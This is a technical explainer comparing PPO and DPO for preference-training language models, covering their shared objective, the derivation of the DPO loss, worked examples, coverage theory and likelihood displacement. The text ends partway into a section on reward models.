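# DPO versus PPO for language model alignment: the comparative evidence and why many claims cannot be reproduced

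## What are PPO and DPO, and how does each train a language model?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use them late in training, when the model already writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, less harmful or closer to a particular style. With PPO, developers first train a second model to score answers, then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning (trial, score and correction) so that its answers score higher. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, much as it would be trained on any other labelled dataset, without a scoring model or reinforcement learning.

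Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a general reinforcement learning method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Another OpenAI team, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* to train GPT-2, a language model, on human comparisons of story continuations and summaries. This combination became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that a change of variables turns the RLHF objective into an ordinary classification loss, so in theory DPO and PPO optimize for the same goal.

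### The training sequence

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

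The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Preference training comes after SFT and works on whole responses, using information about which response is better.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy is a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the response in turn.

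Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one that a person or another model has labelled as chosen and one labelled as rejected. Comparisons are more practical than numerical scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

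*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the PPO stage. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeller would have given a sizeable share of the pairs the opposite label.

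To turn such labels into something a model can learn from, both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

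Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, people prefer each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people prefer the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

A reward model is a network that estimates the hidden reward. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it on preference pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, to minimise

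$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

The loss falls as the score of the chosen response rises relative to the score of the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, their zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

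What remains is to say what a good policy would be. The objective common to PPO-based RLHF and DPO is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model usually taken just after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

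The penalty serves several purposes. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which is the only text the reward model scores accurately. It also preserves variety, because without it the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring response every time. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

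### One step of PPO

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because the objective is an average over responses sampled from the policy. Sampling picks discrete tokens, and no gradient passes from the score back through those picks. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling responses, checking which did better than expected, and making the tokens in them more probable.

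PPO treats writing a response as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and settings for Tülu 2, a model with 13 billion parameters.

Each step starts with a batch of 64 prompts. The current policy generates one response of up to 1,024 tokens for each prompt, and the reward model gives each finished response one score, which is assigned to the last token. Every token, including the last, also receives a KL penalty, $-\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$ and the probabilities are those of that token given everything before it. These per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response, because the log-probability of a response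 is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a response has three tokens, the reward model scores it 0.8, and $\beta$ is 0.05. If the log-ratios of the tokens are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, the penalties are −0.01, +0.005 and −0.02. The second is positive because the policy gives that token less probability than the reference model does. Adding the score to the last token gives per-token rewards of −0.01, 0.005 and 0.78.

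A score of 0.8 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so these numbers alone are not enough to decide which tokens to reinforce. PPO therefore uses a value model, another network that reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the total reward still to come. The advantage is the reward that followed minus the value model's prediction. In the example, the rewards that followed from each point were 0.775, 0.785 and 0.78. If the value model predicted 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the advantages are 0.275, 0.185 and −0.12. Training will make the first two tokens more likely and the last one less likely, although all three belong to the same high-scoring response.

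Practical implementations smooth this estimate with a technique called generalised advantage estimation. Writing $R_t$ for the reward at token $t$ and $V(s_t)$ for the prediction at that point, it computes

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A discount $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards. A lower $\lambda$ relies more on the value model's later predictions, which reduces noise but adds any errors in those predictions. When both are 1, the formula reduces to the plain difference used in the example. Ivison and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.95.

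Then comes the update that gives PPO its character. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old policy, the one that generated the batch. PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearer end of it. Take a clip range $\epsilon$ of 0.2 and a token with an advantage of 2, whose probability has already risen by 30%, so that the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped product is 2.6. The clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the minimum picks 2.4. That value stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio climbs, so the gradient for this token is zero and nothing pushes its probability higher until the next batch.

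Because PPO takes the minimum, clipping is one-sided. If the same token had an advantage of −2, the unclipped product would be −2.6 and the clipped product −2.4. The minimum would be the unclipped product, so the gradient would still lower the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to overshoot in a direction that looks good on the current batch, but does not weaken the correction of a move that looks bad.

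Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74, and the version with neither scored −0.39, worse than a random policy. These results explain why PPO uses clipping, but they come from small networks controlling simulated robots, so they don't show how much clipping matters for a language model.

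PPO compares the policy being trained with two other models. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which never changes, while the ratio in the clipped objective compares it with the old policy, which the trainer replaces after every batch. Ivison and colleagues put the reference model in the ratio's denominator, but Schulman and colleagues put the old policy there, as does *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) in its restatement for language models. PPO's original advantage was that the trainer could make several passes over each batch, with the clip as a safeguard. Ivison and colleagues found that several passes destabilised training and took one gradient step per batch. Under the standard definition, the ratio is then exactly 1 at the moment of the update, so the clip has no effect.

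When the trainer updates the policy, it also updates the value model to reduce the squared error between that model's predictions and the rewards that followed. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and the updated policy.

Some other reinforcement learning methods do not use a value model. REINFORCE uses the total reward of each sampled response and subtracts a simple baseline, such as an average, to reduce noise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt. According to a chapter outline from the publisher Manning, it then computes each response's advantage relative to the group.

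### From the same objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in four steps, starting from the exact solution to the shared objective, which other researchers had already worked out.

Begin by writing out the KL divergence, so that the quantity to maximise becomes the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

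$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. It is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing by the sum $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, known as the partition function, repairs that. The expression is then a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the choice of policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal. So the best policy is

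$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This formula cannot be computed in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the sum would have more than $10^{112}$ terms for the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

The next move turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

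$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response can be written as a measure of how much more probable the response is under the optimal policy than under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

Then this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$. The term cancels, and with it the sum that no computer could evaluate:

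$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell^*(y_1) - \ell^*(y_2)]\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \ell^*(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The last move is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to fit it to the labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

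This is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, hence the subtitle of their paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that the substitution doesn't limit which preferences can be represented. Reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every family of such functions contains one that has the form of an implicit reward.

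For each preference pair, a DPO training step needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The policy generates no text during training. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course implements the whole loss in four lines of code. If the SFT model that produced the responses is not available as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using that.

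Each gradient step on the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response in a pair and pushes down that of the rejected one. The size of this push is $\beta$ times a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is the better one. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the implicit reward later puts the rejected response ahead by 2, the weight rises to 0.88; if it puts the chosen response ahead by 2, the weight drops to 0.12. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, however, so it can fall even while the chosen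 response becomes less probable.

### Two answers, both methods

PPO and DPO reach the same result in an example small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

The closed-form solution multiplies A's probability by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and B's by $e^0 = 1$. That gives 3.69 and 0.5. Their sum, 4.19, is the partition function, and dividing by it yields an optimal policy of about 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. The value of the objective at several policies confirms the result:

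| Probability of A | Average reward | β × KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.88 (optimum) | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Always answering with A earns more reward but pays too much for it in divergence.

PPO reaches the optimum by repeated sampling. For simplicity, this example treats each response as a single token and assumes that the value model predicts accurately. In the first batch, the policy still equals the reference model, so there is no penalty, the expected reward is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A clip range of 0.2 removes the incentive to move further once A's probability reaches 0.6 and B's falls to 0.4. In the next batch, the penalty is no longer zero. A's reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.5 × log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.91, while B's rises to about 0.11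 because B is now less likely than under the reference model. The gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, and it keeps shrinking with each batch. When A's probability reaches 0.88, both responses have a reward of 0.72 after the penalty, so neither has an advantage and the policy stops changing.

DPO reaches the same policy from preference labels alone. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward difference of 1 means that people choose A in about 73% of comparisons. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, where the margin between the implicit rewards is zero. It is lowest, at 0.58, when the model's predicted preference is also 73%, which requires a margin of 1. The policy that produces this margin again has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Its log-ratios are log(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.57 and log(0.12/0.5) ≈ −1.43. Multiplying them by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.28 and −0.72, which differ by 1. Each is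 lower than the original reward of 1 or 0 by $\beta \log Z \approx 0.72$, the term that cancels in the difference.

The example also shows how $\beta$ works in DPO, which has no explicit penalty. Training on the same labels would raise A's probability above 0.9999 with $\beta$ at 0.1, but only to 0.55 with $\beta$ at 5. With a low $\beta$, the model has to move a long way from the reference to express the same preference.

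The agreement is exact because this case assumes two responses, a perfectly accurate reward and unlimited labels, and no real training run meets those conditions.

### Terms for data, rewards and results

Much of the argument about PPO and DPO concerns where the training responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses that existed beforehand, while online training samples new responses as it proceeds. In their standard forms, DPO is offline and PPO is online. Ziegler and colleagues use "online" to describe how they collected human labels: people kept judging new samples during training so that the team could retrain the reward model. PPO sampled from the current policy whether or not the labels were collected online.

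On-policy data are responses generated by the current version of the model. Preference pairs sampled from the SFT model are on-policy when DPO training starts and become less so with each update, while pairs from another model are off-policy from the start. Iterative DPO keeps the data closer to on-policy by training in rounds, with newly sampled and labelled responses for each round. Lambert calls DPO and its variants direct alignment algorithms, meaning methods that train on preferences without a reinforcement learning loop.

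The reward can come from a check instead of a learned model, such as running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known answer to a maths problem. This is called a verifiable reward. PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO can all use one, since they need only a number for each response. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now a separate stage of language model training, alongside SFT and preference training.

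To compare the finished models, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, so it depends on both the opponent and the judge. For example, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, so a 50% win rate would mean that GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries as often as the human ones.

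### How the dispute began

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert recalls that the paper came out while many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it set off a fierce debate over whether preference training needed reinforcement learning. By that autumn, developers had found suitable data and the unusually low learning rates that DPO requires, and its supporters could cite successful, openly released models trained with it, such as Zephyr-β and Tülu 2.

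## Why can two methods with the same objective produce different models?

The proof that DPO and PPO share an optimum describes an idealised case. It needs four conditions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so one hidden reward per response explains every comparison.
- The preference pairs cover all the responses that matter, and the reference model gives each of those responses some probability.
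- The reward model can express the true reward, and the policy can express the best distribution over responses.
- There are enough labels to average out the noise in them, and training reaches the exact optimum.

Some violations of these conditions damage both methods equally, while others pull them apart.

### Preferences that no single score can express

Suppose that people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure corresponds to a reward difference of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, so the difference between A and C must be 2, and people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the actual figure is 73%, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though the order (A, then B, then C) is consistent. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards predict 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

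*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit with a quantity called triangle-curl. For any three responses, take the sum of the log-odds that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Differences between rewards always sum to zero around such a triangle, but the sum in the example is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

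They prove that the best loss DPO can reach exceeds the best possible loss by at most the sum of two terms, one for the model's limited capacity and one for triangle-curl. A larger network shrinks the capacity term but leaves the curl term unchanged. Under extra assumptions that keep the quantities bounded, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to triangle-curl, so adding capacity cannot eliminate the excess.

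When labellers disagree, their pooled preferences may not fit any set of rewards, even if each labeller is consistent. If a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The rewards that best fit these labels are equal for all three responses, so training on the labels would leave the reference model unchanged.

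A poorly fitted policy can still rank responses correctly. The fitted values of 66%, 66% and 80% are all on the correct side of 50%. Wills and colleagues therefore also study the policy's accuracy, meaning how often it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. The guarantee is loose because an excess loss of only 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points.

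This failure alone does not explain why DPO and PPO produce different models. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that the two methods can have the same optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. This is because DPO's change of variables works for any reward function, right or wrong. If both methods fit the same pairs without other restrictions, they learn the same wrong rewards and arrive at the same wrong policy.

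### Labels that look unanimous

The two methods do produce different models when the labels are unanimous. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two responses to a prompt, A and B. People prefer A 80% of the time, so the reward difference is about 1.39. With a strong KL penalty, β = 5, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 57%.

Now suppose the dataset contains a single label for this pair, in favour of A. The estimated preference for A is then 100%, which no finite reward difference can produce. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and at its optimum B has zero probability, whatever the value of β. Three labels would not help much, since all three would favour A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic, and that DPO can overfit badly with few labels per pair.

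In principle, a reward model has the same problem, because the reward difference that best fits its training data is also infinite. In practice, developers regularise the model and stop training early, so its scores remain finite. If the difference stops at 3, PPO with β = 5 gives A a probability of 65%, and β still limits how far the policy moves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting of the reward model keeps the final policy close to the reference, and that DPO loses this benefit because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

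Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. The loss, in the notation used for DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

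The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while this loss sets a target margin and penalises any overshoot. With β = 5 the target is 0.1, so A ends up with a probability of about 52%, even though the only label favoured A.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on small bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions, not on language models. Their argument also concerns the end point of training, which a short run may never approach. In the sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, every label was deterministic because it came from comparing two classifier scores, yet DPO still obtained more reward than PPO at every KL distance they measured. Overfitting is therefore a risk with such labels, but not inevitable.

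*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities could move far from the reference model's while their ratio stayed at its target value. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, but only if the responses in the data come from a policy that can produce every response the reference model can.

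### Responses missing from the data

The best-known theoretical argument against DPO concerns responses missing from the data. It comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which also reports PPO beating DPO across its benchmarks. The paper proves (Theorem 4.1) that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss, so PPO cannot reach some DPO solutions.

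Most of the proof follows from the derivation of DPO. If a reward model minimises its loss on the dataset, the policy that is optimal for its scores also minimises the DPO loss. DPO is therefore vulnerable to reward errors too, because any PPO policy that exploits a flaw in its reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

To show that DPO allows additional solutions, Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses and one preference pair:

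| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Response absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ is the probability of the chosen response and $b$ that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A policy can therefore give the chosen response probability 0.1 and the absent response 0.9 and still have zero loss. PPO cannot reach this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor, and the reference probability of the absent response is zero.

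The argument depends mostly on that zero. The output layer of a language model gives every response a nonzero probability, and the equivalence proof by Rafailov and colleagues assumes this. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. The policy in the middle row still minimises the DPO loss, but PPO can now reach it too. With β = 0.1, this only requires a reward model that scores the absent response 0.61 higher than the chosen one and the rejected one far below both. When every response has a nonzero reference probability and the reward model can give any score, the two methods have the same set of possible solutions.

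The theorem also does not establish whether DPO training would ever reach the bad policy. Suppose each response has its own adjustable parameter and training starts from the modified reference. Each gradient step raises the chosen response's parameter, lowers the rejected response's parameter and leaves the third response's parameter unchanged. The absent response's probability falls from 1% towards zero, and training ends at the good policy.

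However, language models do not have a separate parameter for each response, so a change that affects one answer also affects many others. For example, suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, each with a reference probability of one third. The medium answer has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. The policy can only change how strongly it favours length. Each unit of this preference multiplies the odds of medium over short, and of long over medium, by the same factor. The table gives the optimum in each case, with unlimited labels.

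| Method and data | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with pairs of short and medium answers only | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| PPO, with a reward model that also sees only length and trains on the same pairs | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| PPO, with an accurate reward model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| DPO, with equal numbers of all three pairs | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best policy without the restriction | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |

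People preferred medium answers to short ones, and this policy can fit those labels only by favouring longer answers in general. The long answer, which nobody judged, therefore ends up with most of the probability. The medium answer becomes less likely than it was before training, even though the DPO loss is at its minimum. This bad policy is the only optimum, so training will reach it. The reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

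PPO avoids this outcome only if its reward model has learned that long answers are poor. When the reward model has the same restriction and data as the policy, PPO makes the same mistake. Better coverage also fixes the problem for DPO, which finds the best policy the restriction allows when the data include all three kinds of pairs.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage, meaning that the data must cover whatever any policy under consideration might produce. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, meaning that the data must cover the responses of policies within a limited KL distance of the reference model. The requirements differ because PPO computes its KL penalty on newly sampled responses, so the penalty rises when the policy starts to produce responses that are unlikely under the reference model,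 while the DPO loss depends only on the responses in its dataset. The paper proposes a hybrid method that keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples.

The length example does not meet even the weaker requirement of partial coverage, because the reference model gives long answers a third of the time and the data contain none.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about DPO using another constructed case. When the set of possible rewards is restricted, DPO can extrapolate wrongly to responses outside the dataset and lower the probability of the preferred responses inside it. A large β prevents this overfitting but biases the result. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss, a common remedy, also fails in this case.

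Xu and colleagues tested their prediction on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using small neural networks as the policy and reward model. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some responses outside the data, but PPO gave them low probability and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues credit this to the explicit KL penalty. The experiment confirms that trained networks can shift probability towards unseen responses. However, the shift was far smaller than in the three-response example, and one toy problem cannot show how often it happens in language models.

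### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Language models show one symptom that the length example predicts. During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls even as the loss decreases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Lambert shows the same pattern in a DPO run with Olmo 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters.

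The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −50 to −55 and the rejected response's from −52 to −70. The log-ratios are then −5 and −18, so the margin is 0.1 × 13 = 1.3. The loss drops from 0.693 to about 0.241, which looks like successful training. The rejected response has become about 66 million times less likely, but the chosen response has also become about 148 times less likely.

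When some responses lose probability, others must gain it. A response with a log-probability of −50 has almost no probability to lose, but the parameter change that lowers it also shifts the probabilities of many similar responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement of probability benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

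To find out where the probability goes, they reduced the problem to a single prompt and answers of one token. The prompts contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained three models with DPO and recorded the largest fall in the probability of the chosen token, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token |
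|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the tokens that became more likely were mostly variants of the chosen one, such as "yes" in lower case. When the two had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often became more likely. For example, training OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never" increased the probability of "Yes".

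Razin and colleagues trace this to how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. In a simplified example, suppose each token's vector is a single number, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, so the step moves the state in the positive direction. A move of one unit widens the margin between "No" and "Never" as intended, by lowering the score of "No" by one and that of "Never" by two, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by one.

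For longer responses, the internal states throughout the response also matter. Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, $\langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$, where $S_c$ and $S_r$ are the sums of the internal states over the chosen and rejected responses. They predicted that pairs with higher scores would cause more displacement. To test this, they selected five groups of 512 pairs at different levels of the score from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more displacement it caused. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

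Their safety experiment shows how much harm this can do. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses from each model for every unsafe prompt. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. DPO training on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on the test prompts.

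For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly raised the probability of one refusal relative to another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised them, but by less. The models had generated the responses themselves, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the fall in refusal rates.

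The experiment is strong evidence about DPO but weaker evidence about how DPO compares with PPO, because it did not include a PPO run. PPO would have sampled some compliant answers during training, and if the reward model scored them below refusals, training would have pushed their probability back down. This advantage is plausible but depends on the reward model having learned to score refusals higher from the minority of pairs that contained both kinds of answer. Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that in those settings the probability moved to responses of similar quality.

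### What a separate reward model can add

Training a reward model adds no information about people's preferences, since it uses the same labels as DPO. Sampling from the policy adds none either, so it is not obvious why the extra stage should ever help.

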